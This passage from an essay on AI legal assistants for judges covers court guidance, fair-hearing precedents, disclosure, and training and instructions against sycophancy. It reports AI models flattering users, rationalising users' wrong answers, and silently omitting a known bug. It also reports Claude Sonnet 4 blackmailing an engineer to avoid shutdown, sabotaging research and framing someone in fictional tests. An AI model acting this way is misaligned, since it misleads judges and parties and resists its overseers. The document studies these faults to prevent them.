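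The guidance is still interim, and the courts have not published the 2025 text. In September 2026 Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the federal courts' AI task force, said that the task force had made 30 recommendations and might present more within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026).

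Rodriguez, four other judges and a professor had already published their own non-binding guidelines, *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines say judges may use AI to check whether the parties' filings "misstated the law or omitted relevant legal authority", which is what the assistant did in version A. They also warn judges about confirmation bias, which here means accepting an AI's answer because it matches what they already believe. Of all this guidance, they come closest to addressing the problem of an assistant that agrees too readily, but they rely on the judge to resist the agreement and set no requirements for the assistant.

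New York's court system has an AI policy for its judges and staff that distinguishes private models, which operate under court supervision, from those connected to public systems. According to a Reuters account relayed by PYMNTS, a business news site, judges and staff remain responsible for their own work. The account mentions no procedure for when an AI disagrees with a judge.

#### The European Union

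The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates AI by level of risk and treats some systems as high-risk because of their purpose. These include systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

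Leaving the decision to the judge does not take an assistant out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. Cuatrecasas adds that lawyers' own tools fall outside the category because lawyers do not act on behalf of a court. The same research product could therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it but unregulated by these rules when a law firm does.

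Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse the output. These provisions protect a judge who might rely too heavily on the system, but they do not require it to report contrary authority or to keep a correct answer when the judge objects. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which might cover failures to do either if regulators count the omission of a relevant court decision as an inaccuracy.

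The Act makes exceptions for some systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as one that only improves work a person has already finished. A tool that tidied the language of a completed ruling might qualify. The exception would be harder to claim if the tool also flagged that the ruling contradicted a binding decision. A cautious vendor might therefore remove the legal check, which would leave the judge worse informed.

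#### Pakistan

Pakistan's Supreme Court addressed automation bias directly in an April 2025 judgment by Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah. According to the Daily Times' *SC recommends AI guidelines for judiciary in landmark verdict* (2025), the court accepted AI for research and drafting but required judges always to verify its output. It said that delegating core decisions to AI would be misconduct and violate due process. The court also asked two national bodies to write detailed guidelines. The country's trial courts were already using JudgeGPT, so there was a real risk of judges relying on AI advice. The article does not mention the opposite risk, that a judge might dismiss correct advice.

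### Two rulings that judges withdrew

Two incidents in the summer of 2025 explain much of the emphasis on verification. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion refusing to dismiss an investor suit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyer pointed out in a letter to the court that the opinion contained false quotations and misdescribed cases. Judge Neals withdrew it the day after the letter. Neals (2025) later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that chambers had issued an early draft by mistake.

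The opinion mistakenly cited some contrary rulings as support. It said that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Judge Neals reached the same result in a corrected opinion in late August, Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reported.

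On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order misquoted the law, named parties who were not in the case and referred to four people who did not appear in it. The state's lawyers raised the errors, and he replaced the order three days later. He first called the mistakes clerical. He later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that the version issued was an early draft that had skipped the usual review (Wingate, 2025).

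Judge Neals now has a written ban on using generative AI for legal research and drafting, though he distinguishes generative AI from ordinary research tools with built-in AI. Judge Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attach printed copies of the cited cases. Some of their colleagues prefer to teach staff to use AI well. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Judge Allison Goddard advised courts to "run towards technology", and Rodriguez said he requires his staff to check AI content in Westlaw or Lexis.

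Printed copies would expose an invented case or a reversed outcome, but not a decision the draft never mentions, such as the one in version A. A policy should therefore also require a search for authority against the draft.

In both incidents, the opposing lawyers found the mistakes because they could read the ruling. They can't read a private memo. Judge Scott Schlegel, another of the judges behind the 2025 guidelines, explained in the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* why judges' errors matter more than lawyers': "When judges do it, it becomes the law." Asking the parties about a decision before ruling lets them catch an error while it is still easy to correct.

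### A case that neither side cited

American courts follow a principle called party presentation, under which the parties choose the issues and the judge decides between their arguments. The Supreme Court enforced it in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant, had charged clients to apply for a benefit whose deadline they had missed. A jury convicted her under a law against encouraging non-citizens to stay in the country unlawfully. On appeal, she argued that the law did not cover her conduct and that, if it did, her conviction violated her constitutional rights.

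The appeals court invited three outside organisations to make an argument the parties had not made, that the law was unconstitutional because it also restricted the speech of many other people. It then struck the law down on that ground. The Supreme Court unanimously set the decision aside because the appeals court had transformed the case. Justice Ginsburg described the principle that courts rely on the parties' arguments as "supple, not ironclad", so judges keep some freedom to go beyond them.

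That freedom is greater for legal authorities than for issues. In *Kamen v. Kemper Financial Services* (1991), the Supreme Court held that once an issue is properly before a court, the judge may identify and apply the correct law even if the parties argued for something else. Otherwise, if both sides' lawyers missed the same decision, the judge would have to misstate the law, and the error might affect later litigants.

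In version A, the missing decision concerns how to count the time, a question the defendant raised by arguing that the claim was late. If the assistant had instead suggested that the one-year limit was unconstitutional, and the judge had adopted that idea, the case would look much more like *Sineneng-Smith*. An assistant can generate such ideas in seconds, so it should label any point outside the parties' dispute as a new issue.

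Whether a judge may use a decision is a separate question from whether the judge should invite argument first. *Day v. McDonough* (2006), which also involved a miscounted time limit, addressed both. A prisoner had asked a federal court to review his conviction. The state accepted that he had applied in time, but a judge noticed that the state had miscounted the days and the application was late. The Supreme Court allowed courts to correct such a mistake on their own initiative, but only after giving the parties fair notice and a chance to respond.

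California distinguishes new issues from new authorities more explicitly. A state statute requires appeals courts to invite further briefs before they decide a case on an issue that no party proposed or briefed. In *People v. Alice* (2007), the state's supreme court held that the statute does not require this for every new authority or line of analysis on an issue the parties could already have addressed. Consulting the parties about each extra citation would cause long delays. Under this rule, a court could probably rely on the decision in version A without asking the parties.

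But even a judge who isn't required to invite the parties' comments may do better to invite them. If the new decision only adds to a point that the parties argued, their comments are unlikely to matter. The judge should ask for comments if the decision would reverse the planned result, as in version A. The side that would now lose would have good reason to feel ambushed, and it may know of a later amendment or a flaw in the assistant's reading.

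The judge must also avoid appearing to rescue one side. In version A, the defendant could object that the court has done his opponent's work. The best answer is that the assistant routinely searches for authority on both sides. An invitation to comment also gives the defendant an equal chance to respond.

A judge may look up law, but the American Bar Association's model rules for judges forbid them to investigate the facts of a case on their own. In version B, the assistant therefore should not search the internet to find out whether the claimant was too ill to instruct a lawyer. The judge can ask the parties for evidence instead.

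### The European right to answer an adviser

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted this to mean that the parties must have the chance to know about and comment on any submission meant to influence the decision, even one from a neutral official.

*Vermeulen v. Belgium* (1996) concerned an *avocat général*, a lawyer who gave Belgium's highest court an independent opinion on each case. He spoke last at the hearing of Frans Vermeulen's appeal against a bankruptcy ruling, advised the court to reject the appeal, and then joined the judges' private discussion as an adviser. Vermeulen could not reply. Nobody doubted the official's independence, but the European court still found a violation, because an impartial opinion can be wrong and can influence the judges.

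*Kress v. France* (2001) concerned a similar adviser, the Government Commissioner at France's highest administrative court. The parties could ask in advance for the general direction of the Commissioner's opinion and send the judges a written reply afterwards. If the Commissioner raised a new ground, the court would adjourn so that they could comment. The European court found these arrangements fair, but it found a violation because the Commissioner then attended the judges' private discussion. A party who had just heard the Commissioner argue against him could reasonably fear that the Commissioner would influence the judges further there.

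The memos of a judge's AI assistant can probably stay private, though the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on such an assistant. In *Marc-Antoine v. France* (2013), the court rejected a complaint that a party had not received the draft prepared by the judge assigned to report on the case. It regarded the draft as an internal working document. An assistant that works only for the judge resembles that reporting judge, or a law clerk, more than it resembles an official who addresses the court in public.

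In *Clinique des Acacias v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation when French judges decided a case on a ground they had raised themselves without letting the parties comment. If the ruling in version A came from a European court, the claimant could argue that the distinction about the cause of his hospital stay was such a ground, because the judge devised it after the briefs were in and used it to decide the case against the claimant.

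### Disclosing the assistant's disagreement

A judge might tell the parties about the higher court's decision without telling them that an AI found it or that the AI thinks the planned dismissal is wrong. The arguments for disclosure differ for each of these facts.

The rules on private communications provide one argument for telling the parties about the AI's advice. Under the code of conduct for US federal judges, a judge may seek written advice from an outside legal expert only after notifying the parties and giving them a chance to respond. The judge may consult court staff without notifying the parties. Nobody has settled whether an AI assistant is more like an outside expert or a member of staff. It works in chambers like a clerk, but an outside company built it, and one model may advise thousands of courts. Dixon and colleagues warn that advice from AI can expose judges to influences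 the parties "have not had an opportunity to address or rebut". They add that local rules may require disclosure.

Disclosing the disagreement to the parties could also improve the ruling. They know the case well and have a motive to find weak points in the assistant's reasoning or the judge's, such as a precedent the assistant misread. The losing side could see that the judge had considered the objection.

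However, a published objection would give the losing party an easy talking point on appeal. The appeals court would have to decide how much weight to give the objection, even though it might be mistaken. Judges who expected their assistants' objections to be quoted against them might ask the assistant fewer questions or choose one that seldom objects. Some would follow the assistant to avoid embarrassment, much as Chinese judges may follow a deviation alert. *Kress* suggests a further difficulty. If the court published the assistant's view and then kept using the assistant to draft the ruling, the party it had opposed might fear that it was still influencing the court.

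English practice does not require this kind of disclosure. Under the 2025 guidance, judges "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. The rules for evidence may become stricter. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, recommended that people declare AI use in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Treating evidence differently from judges' research makes sense because AI can alter a witness's account in ways that nobody else can detect, whereas anyone can look up a published decision.

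The EU will require more once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. Anyone who uses a system the Act lists as high-risk to help make decisions about people will have to inform those people. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that affect them. A court might satisfy both requirements by describing what the assistant did, without publishing the assistant's opinion. In the United States, policies conflict. The R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that one Texas federal district requires a statement on the first page of any AI-assisted filing, while New York's court system discourages disclosure requirements. These policies concern what parties file and don't address the judge's own assistant.

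The best default is for the judge to disclose the authority and keep the assistant's opinion private. If a decision could change the result, the parties need to know its name and the question it raises. They don't need the assistant's opinion of it, because the decision has the same legal weight whoever found it. If the assistant has only an opinion, as in version B, the judge should give the parties the two conflicting decisions and let them argue about which is better. A notice that "the court used AI" gives them almost nothing to respond to, but the judge must still give it where a rule requires it.

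### Keeping a record

Chambers can keep a private record of each disagreement even if they disclose nothing. It would contain the judge's question, the authorities found, the assistant's answer and any later correction, and would help if someone later questioned a ruling. Judge Neals found out that an intern had used ChatGPT only after the draft had left chambers. A log might have shown this earlier if the intern had used a tool that chambers controlled.

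Records of a judge's exchanges with an AI assistant may not stay private, which is the objection to keeping them. Federal judges traditionally treat their chambers papers as their own, but a software company may hold a copy of every exchange with its model. A litigant could try to obtain that copy, and a leak could reveal how a judge was thinking before the decision. A judge who fears this may stop testing doubtful ideas on the assistant, which is when a candid answer would be most useful.

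In European courts, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and their users to keep the logs for at least six months. It does not require anyone to show the logs to the parties. Elsewhere, a court can store the record on its own systems, restrict access to the chambers concerned, and set a date for deleting it, such as the end of the appeal period.

### How fair people find a judge who consults an algorithm

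Judges might also hesitate to disclose AI advice because disclosure could reduce public trust. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who rated the fairness of decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

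People regarded decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. Adding a human reviewer, even one who barely examined the recommendation, removed this gap among White and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. A court should therefore not assume that every group will be equally reassured.

This is mildly encouraging for a judge who consults an assistant and still makes the decision, because disclosing the advice may reduce trust only slightly. But careless review reassured people as much as careful review did, so their approval doesn't show that a judge checked anything. The researchers call the danger "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. A court could reassure the public by announcing that a judge reviews every AI output, even if the judge signs each one without checking it.

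The experiments were about recommended outcomes, not legal research, so people may feel differently about an assistant that found a missing case. They may also feel differently about a judge who overruled correct advice. Either way, the right to comment isn't only about making a procedure look fair, because a party who sees the decision in time can correct a mistake that a satisfied observer would never notice.

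### The parties' turn in version A

The judge in version A should have consulted the parties before signing. The assistant can draft a short order for the judge to send as soon as the judge has confirmed that the decision is real and relevant:

> Through its own research, the court has found a decision of the higher court that neither party cited. In that decision, the higher court held that the one-year limit pauses while a claimant is in hospital. According to the record, this claimant spent three months in hospital for an illness unrelated to the accident. Each party may file up to three pages within seven days on whether the decision applies and whether the cause of the stay matters.

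The order gives the decision's name and citation in full. It doesn't reveal which way the judge leans or what the assistant thinks. If a local rule requires the court to disclose its use of AI, the judge can add a sentence to the order disclosing it.

The claimant's lawyer can now argue, as the assistant did privately, that the cause of the stay doesn't matter. The defendant's lawyer can argue that it does, and might also argue that the claimant gave up the point by leaving it out of his brief, a possibility neither the judge nor the assistant had considered. The assistant should check the authorities cited in both replies before the judge decides.

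If the judge has already signed the ruling, the claimant in a US federal court would have 28 days after judgment to ask the same judge to change it, instead of going straight to an appeal. His lawyer could then answer the distinction for the first time, but would have to persuade a judge who had already published a decision against the claimant.

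## Training a model to be candid with expert users

No current rule on judges' use of AI requires an assistant to keep a correct answer when the judge objects. In version A the assistant kept its answer, but whether a real one would do the same depends largely on its training. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long descriptions of how their models should behave.

### What developers ask of their models

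Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants for its model Claude. Claude should almost never lie, and should not create a false impression by choosing which true things to mention. It should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. If a plan looks mistaken, Claude should say so and then respect the decision of the person in charge.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses the same issues with worked examples. The table uses the October 2025 version. OpenAI has since revised the spec, most recently in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

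| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out facts | Claude shares relevant information by default, though other considerations can outweigh this | An omission counts as a lie if it would materially change the user's understanding |
| Instructions to deceive the user | A business may restrict what Claude reveals but not have it lie | An explicit instruction can override the honesty rule |
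| The user's stated opinion | Claude gives its real assessment, even if unwelcome | The facts in the answer must not change to suit it |
| Uncertainty | Claude's confidence should match the evidence | The model uses ordinary words, and gives percentages only on request |
| After the user decides | Claude respects the decision | The model respects it and does not keep arguing |

Both standards require the assistant in version A to report the higher court's decision. The judge asked only for cases that support dismissal, but under OpenAI's rules, only an explicit request can switch off the honesty default. The judge could have made such a request by writing "list only the dismissals, I have read the other side."

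The standards give less guidance on how to respond if the judge replies, "I don't think that case applies." In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model restates the scientific consensus and adds that it isn't there to persuade. That is a sensible way to end a pointless argument, but a judge needs more, because a judge's mistake could harm the parties. The assistant should also reread the decision and show what it checked.

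Some of OpenAI's defaults suit a member of the public better than a judge. Under these defaults, the model should avoid giving definitive legal advice and may suggest seeing a licensed professional. A vendor can turn this behavior off, and should do so when the user is a court.

OpenAI's rule on editing matters more, because judges often ask for help with a finished draft. If a user in a chat asks for a small change to code that contains a bug, the model should make the change and mention the bug. If a program sends the same request with instructions to return only the edited code, the model should neither fix nor mention the bug. A court system's "improve this text" button could easily send the second kind of request. A model that followed its instructions would then return a polished dismissal without warning the judge about the binding decision.

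Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that its models meet these standards. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's Model Spec "a north star", and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 broke a rule that OpenAI had already written down. According to *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training a legal assistant on judges' ratings could lead it to flatter judges in the same way.

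Candor can also vary with the subject. In an Anthropic study quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The quoted figures do not cover legal work, where the rate could be high even if the average is low.

### Opinions unrelated to the right answer

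If users in the training data are usually right, a model can score well by agreeing with them. In the invented figures used earlier, a judge's first view is right in 85% of cases, so a model trained on that judge's files could get 85% of the available reward by always agreeing, without learning any law.

In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google published a simple way to break this link. They took true and false statements from public collections of language tasks and paired each with an invented user who agreed or disagreed with it at random. They removed the statements that the model could not judge correctly by itself, and trained it briefly on the rest. Since the user's opinion matched the truth only by chance, following it did not help the model answer correctly.

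After this training, the models repeated users' views up to about ten percentage points less often on questions with no right answer. The larger models also mostly stopped agreeing with users who claimed to believe obviously false sums. Removing the statements the model could not classify as true or false was essential, presumably because a model can learn little from being trained to ignore the user when it can't work out the answer itself.

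A legal version could use the late claim twice, once with a judge who hopes to dismiss it and once with a judge who hopes to let it proceed. The model should describe the higher court's holding the same way in both.

The method needs known answers, which version B does not have. In 2024 James Chua and colleagues avoided this requirement with consistency training. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo a question without any misleading cue, such as a user's suggested answer, and recorded its reasoning. They then added the cue and trained the model to produce the same reasoning anyway. On tasks outside the training set, the trained model's reasoning was biased by that cue 86% less often. In version B, a developer could train an assistant this way to give the same description of the two conflicting decisions whichever one the judge prefers. However, the model learns to repeat its first answer even if that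 answer was poor.

Both methods also teach the model to give the user's opinion no weight as evidence. That is right for the text of a binding decision, which the assistant can read for itself, but on many other questions an experienced judge's doubt is a reason to check again.

### Learning to hold firm and to give way

In 2024, Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal introduced persuasion-balanced training, a method meant to teach models both to resist misleading persuasion and to accept helpful persuasion. It starts with two models discussing a trivia question on which they may disagree. At each turn, the researchers generate several possible replies and continue the discussion from each one, producing a tree of conversations. They then check which branches end in the right answer.

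This allows the researchers to compare replies made at the same point. Replies that hold firm tend to lead to better endings when a model has the right answer and the other model is pressing a wrong one, while replies that accept the correction do better when the first model is wrong. The researchers used examples of both kinds to train models to prefer the replies with better endings.

Models trained only to resist persuasion became poor at accepting good corrections, and those trained only to accept corrections became easier to mislead. Training models to do both gave the best results when good corrections were mixed with misleading ones. It also made models more resistant to misinformation and to a bare "Are you sure?" Discussions between small models produced training data that improved much larger ones, so the method need not be expensive.

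When a strong and a weak model worked together without this training, the team's result depended on which model spoke first. After the training, the strong model more consistently improved the weak one's performance. Chambers want something similar from a judge and an assistant, since either may be right about the law. But the experiments used trivia questions with one short answer, there was no hierarchy between the speakers, and the other speaker was a model with no power to decide anything. They therefore don't show how well the skill would hold up when the user is a judge.

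### Rewards for honest confidence

Ordinary training for accuracy gives a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The model loses nothing by sounding certain when it is guessing. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues added a penalty for misplaced confidence. The model gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right, and its reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

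Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70%, it earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 when right and −0.49 when wrong, an average of 0.49. If it claims certainty, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.40. In general, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns on average

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores best by reporting its confidence honestly. The most likely answer also scores highest, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer that it can be surer about.

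The same formula discourages the assistant from deferring to the judge when it still believes its own answer. In the earlier example, the assistant was still 92% sure of the binding decision after the judge objected without giving a reason. If it keeps its answer and states 92%, it scores about 0.85 on average. If it switches to the judge's answer, which has an 8% chance of being right, it scores less than 0.01 on average, even if it honestly states 8%. The formula has this effect only if someone grades the answer against the law. If the judge's approval determines which answers count as right, the formula rewards confident agreement.

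Damani and colleagues reduced the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03 on a set of factual questions that take several steps to answer, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement was smaller on kinds of questions not included in the training. The method offers little for version B, because no answer is right and any score would reflect the labeller's preference. A developer could still use it there on narrower questions that do have answers, such as whether a binding decision exists.

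### Training on reasons as well as conduct

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that simply showing a model thousands of examples of good conduct achieved surprisingly little. They were trying to correct a different fault from lack of candor. In fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

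The researchers first generated scenarios that resembled the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on these reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and voicing objections while leaving the final decision to humans, and deleted those instructions before training. The model behaved equally well in the new examples but also explained its values, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. With almost three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

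A much smaller set worked just as well. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice, so the model itself was never tempted. The researchers produced each example in several steps:

1. They divided Anthropic's constitution into sections and had a model invent a difficult situation related to one of them.
2. Claude wrote the user's request and then improved it.
3. Claude answered, with instructions to follow the constitution.
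4. Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Most of the reduction in misconduct came from the last step. Without it, the misconduct rate was 19%. The full set contained about three million tokens, or pieces of words, roughly one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like scenarios.

In a similar training example for judicial work, a new law clerk might ask whether to show the judge a binding decision that undermines a nearly finished opinion. A good answer would explain that the judge has to follow the decision, that the parties would bear the cost of an appeal, and that the judge remains free to distinguish the case. The assistant would learn why candor and deference belong together, which an instruction to "report contrary authority" doesn't include.

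Nobody has shown that this would work for sycophancy towards judges. Kutasov and colleagues tested their methods on blackmail and sabotage, mainly in small and mid-sized models, and they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Refusing to blackmail someone also requires no legal knowledge, but even a model that had learned to be candid could misread a case's holding.

### What written reasoning can hide

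Feng and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning usually reduces sycophancy but can also supply bad arguments for the user's view. Models that reason before answering may therefore not need less of this training. Feng and colleagues' analysis of the reasoning shows what the training has to correct.

On questions with a right answer, the most common fault was inconsistent reasoning, which supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly ended with the one the user had suggested. A clerk who read the reasoning could notice the mismatch. On questions without a right answer, the usual fault was a one-sided argument that listed the advantages of the user's choice and ignored its drawbacks. All six models were also more sycophantic on these questions. In version B, such a memo would contain nothing false and would read like ordinary advocacy for one of the two decisions.

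Feng and colleagues estimated which answer three small open models favoured at ten points in their reasoning. When a model ended up agreeing with the user, its lean towards the user's answer had usually grown during its reasoning. When a model recovered from that lean, the text rarely mentioned the user's suggestion. Open disagreement is therefore a poor sign of independence, and a developer who rewarded it might get more disagreement without better answers.

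A reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalize a memo whose conclusion doesn't follow from its reasoning, or one that omits the best case for the other side. Reviewers should also check for both faults. They can do this more reliably if they don't know which result the judge wanted.

### The overcorrected assistant

An assistant trained only to resist objections can do as much harm as one that always gives in. In the invented example used earlier, the assistant answers 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 800 right. The judge objects to 160 of the right answers and 180 of the wrong ones.

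If the assistant never changes its mind, it ends with 800 right answers. If it always gives way, it loses 160 and gains 180, ending with 820. With an expert user, never changing an answer can therefore be slightly worse than always giving way. If the assistant rechecks each challenged answer, keeping 90% of the right ones and correcting 80% of the wrong ones, it ends with 928.

A stubborn assistant also fails to use what the judge knows. If the judge replies that the legislature amended the statute last year, an assistant that treats every objection as pressure might defend the old law by accurately quoting a decision that no longer controls.

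Overcorrection can also lead a model to object for show. If reviewers give credit for "pushing back", a model can earn it by adding a mild criticism to every ruling. Such objections are easy to make and look independent, but they are still false alarms. Training should reward an objection only if it is correct and could affect the ruling, and should reward plain agreement when the judge is right.

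Developers may want a training set in which the judge is wrong half of the time, so that the model isn't rewarded for agreeing by default. But the model can then learn to expect real judges to be wrong that often. Suppose it finds a clue that is twice as likely to appear when the judge is wrong. When the clue appears, the chance of error is 67% if judges err in half of all cases, but only 26% if they err in 15%. A model that relied on the 67% figure when assisting real judges would raise far too many false alarms, so the last stage of training should use a realistic proportion.

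### A training set for judicial work

A suitable set of examples would contain several versions of each dispute that differ in only one respect, such as what the judge wants, the reason the judge gives, or the law.

| Situation | What the model should learn to do |
|---|---|
| The judge is right and asks for confirmation | Confirm it, without adding a token objection |
| The judge is right and cites a new statute or a page of the record | Check it, change the answer and name the reason |
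| The judge is right but gives no reason | Check again, find the mistake and correct it |
| The judge is wrong and gives no reason | Keep the answer and show what it checked |
| The judge is wrong and cites a real case that doesn't fit | Explain the difference from the text of the case |
| The law is unsettled | Give both lines of authority and call neither an error |
| The judge makes a lawful discretionary choice | Accept it, unless the judge overlooked a required factor |
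| The judge asks only for editing, but the draft conflicts with binding law | Edit the draft and report the conflict separately |

In the training examples, the judge's tone should be unrelated to whether the judge is right about the law, so some irritated judges should be right and some courteous ones wrong. Otherwise the model may learn that an angry judge is probably mistaken.

Appeals can provide examples in which a higher court has already reviewed the trial judge's ruling, but their outcomes are not consistently reliable as correct answers. Losing parties choose which rulings to appeal, so appealed rulings may not be typical. An appeals court that upholds a discretionary choice has found it lawful, not necessarily best. A reversal may rest on a decision issued after the trial judge ruled. Well-known cases may also be in the model's earlier training data, so it could recall the result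 without doing the research. Developers could keep the real law and invent new facts, as in the late claim, then have lawyers confirm that the new facts did not change the answer unexpectedly.

The labellers need legal training in the relevant jurisdiction, access to a citator and enough time to read the cases. Former law clerks and retired judges are good candidates. At least two should work out the law separately before they learn what the judge in the example thinks, because they too may defer to judges. If they still disagree after comparing sources, the example belongs with the unsettled questions, because forcing a majority answer on it would teach the model false certainty. Disagreement will be common on matters of quality, as it was between the two law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's study.

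A model can easily draft and vary the examples, but neither it nor a general reward model should certify that the answers are correct. Kutasov and colleagues tried to select good transcripts with the model Anthropic used at the time to score responses. This worked less well than a simple filter for misconduct, because the scoring model was poor at assessing proper conduct in that setting. A scoring model that can't identify which courts' decisions bind which other courts would have the same trouble with legal memos.

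Working judges could supply realistic objections, but their files are confidential, and judges who label examples from their own cases are evaluating their own work. A court system that buys an assistant could instead pay an independent panel to produce the labeled examples, then share them with all its vendors, holding some back for testing.

### Instructions to a deployed assistant

Most chambers can't retrain a model, but they can give it standing instructions, and some evidence suggests that wording helps. Feng and colleagues found that just asking for step-by-step reasoning moved the three open models they examined away from the suggested wrong answer before they had written a word. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, extra instructions also changed how the model explained itself.

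Instructions based on this evidence, and on the practice of law clerks, might read:

> State the legal question neutrally before you search, and look for authority on both sides. Start with any binding authority against my planned ruling, even if I ask only for supporting cases or for editing. If I object, reread the source and tell me what you checked. Change your answer when you find a reason to, and tell me what it is. If my view is sound, say so without adding an objection. Once I have considered your point and decided, follow my decision unless you find something new.

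Each sentence corrects a specific fault. "Be critical" or "don't be sycophantic" wouldn't specify what the judge wants, so the model might just raise more objections. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to assess a ruling as a legal scholar, it disagreed more often, but the defendant's character, which was irrelevant, began to affect its verdicts.

Instructions also fail in ways that chambers may not notice. In the Bologna study, models followed the altered texts even after a warning that documents might mislead. The vendor's instructions, which the judge may never see, can conflict with the chambers' instructions, and OpenAI's order of authority puts the vendor's first. A long, heated conversation may also weaken a rule given at the start. No published trial appears to have measured how much standing instructions make an assistant more candid with a judge.

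Keeping the judge's view out of the research is more dependable. Software can extract the legal question from the request and send it to a separate session that contains no sign of the planned ruling, so the model can't adjust its findings to match. The software can then compare the findings with the judge's draft. This protects only the research, because the judge still has to discuss the result with an assistant that has access to both the findings and the judge's view.

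### Whether the training carries over

A model that learns candor in training exercises may not show it when advising a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader training. Sonnet's training had made the test less informative without removing the underlying fault.

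Consistency training has a similar limit. Chua and colleagues reduced biased reasoning by 86% for the kind of cue they trained on, but by only 37% on average for other kinds. An assistant trained to resist a judge's stated opinion might therefore still be swayed by a leading question or a skilful brief.

Variety in the training helps. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, and it did not carry over well to work in which the model used tools. Kutasov and colleagues later added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to conversations that never needed the tools. This small change made the model's conduct improve faster on their tests. An assistant for judges should therefore practise with case databases, long records, draft opinions and several rounds of revision, because a short exchange about one legal question is only a small part of the job.

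The product's name may also matter. In one test with a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the other names made the model act less like the character it had learned in training. Legal vendors routinely sell another company's model under their own brand. Nobody appears to have tested whether rebranding makes a model less candid, but a vendor could do so by running the same cases under both names.

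A vendor may also retrain the model on legal documents or drafting, which could make it less candid. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived a further round of training, but that round was itself aimed at preventing harm. Another 2026 study, in which Anthropic used AI agents to develop alignment training, did not test whether the gains would last through extensive training on other tasks. The constitution may not fully apply to such a product either, since Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A court that buys a specialised assistant therefore can't rely on the published standard for the general model it is built on.

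## Testing whether an assistant is candid with a judge

A court can test an assistant before adopting it. The test should match how judges would use the assistant, with the vendor's instructions, the chambers' instructions and the legal database all in place.

### Matched cases

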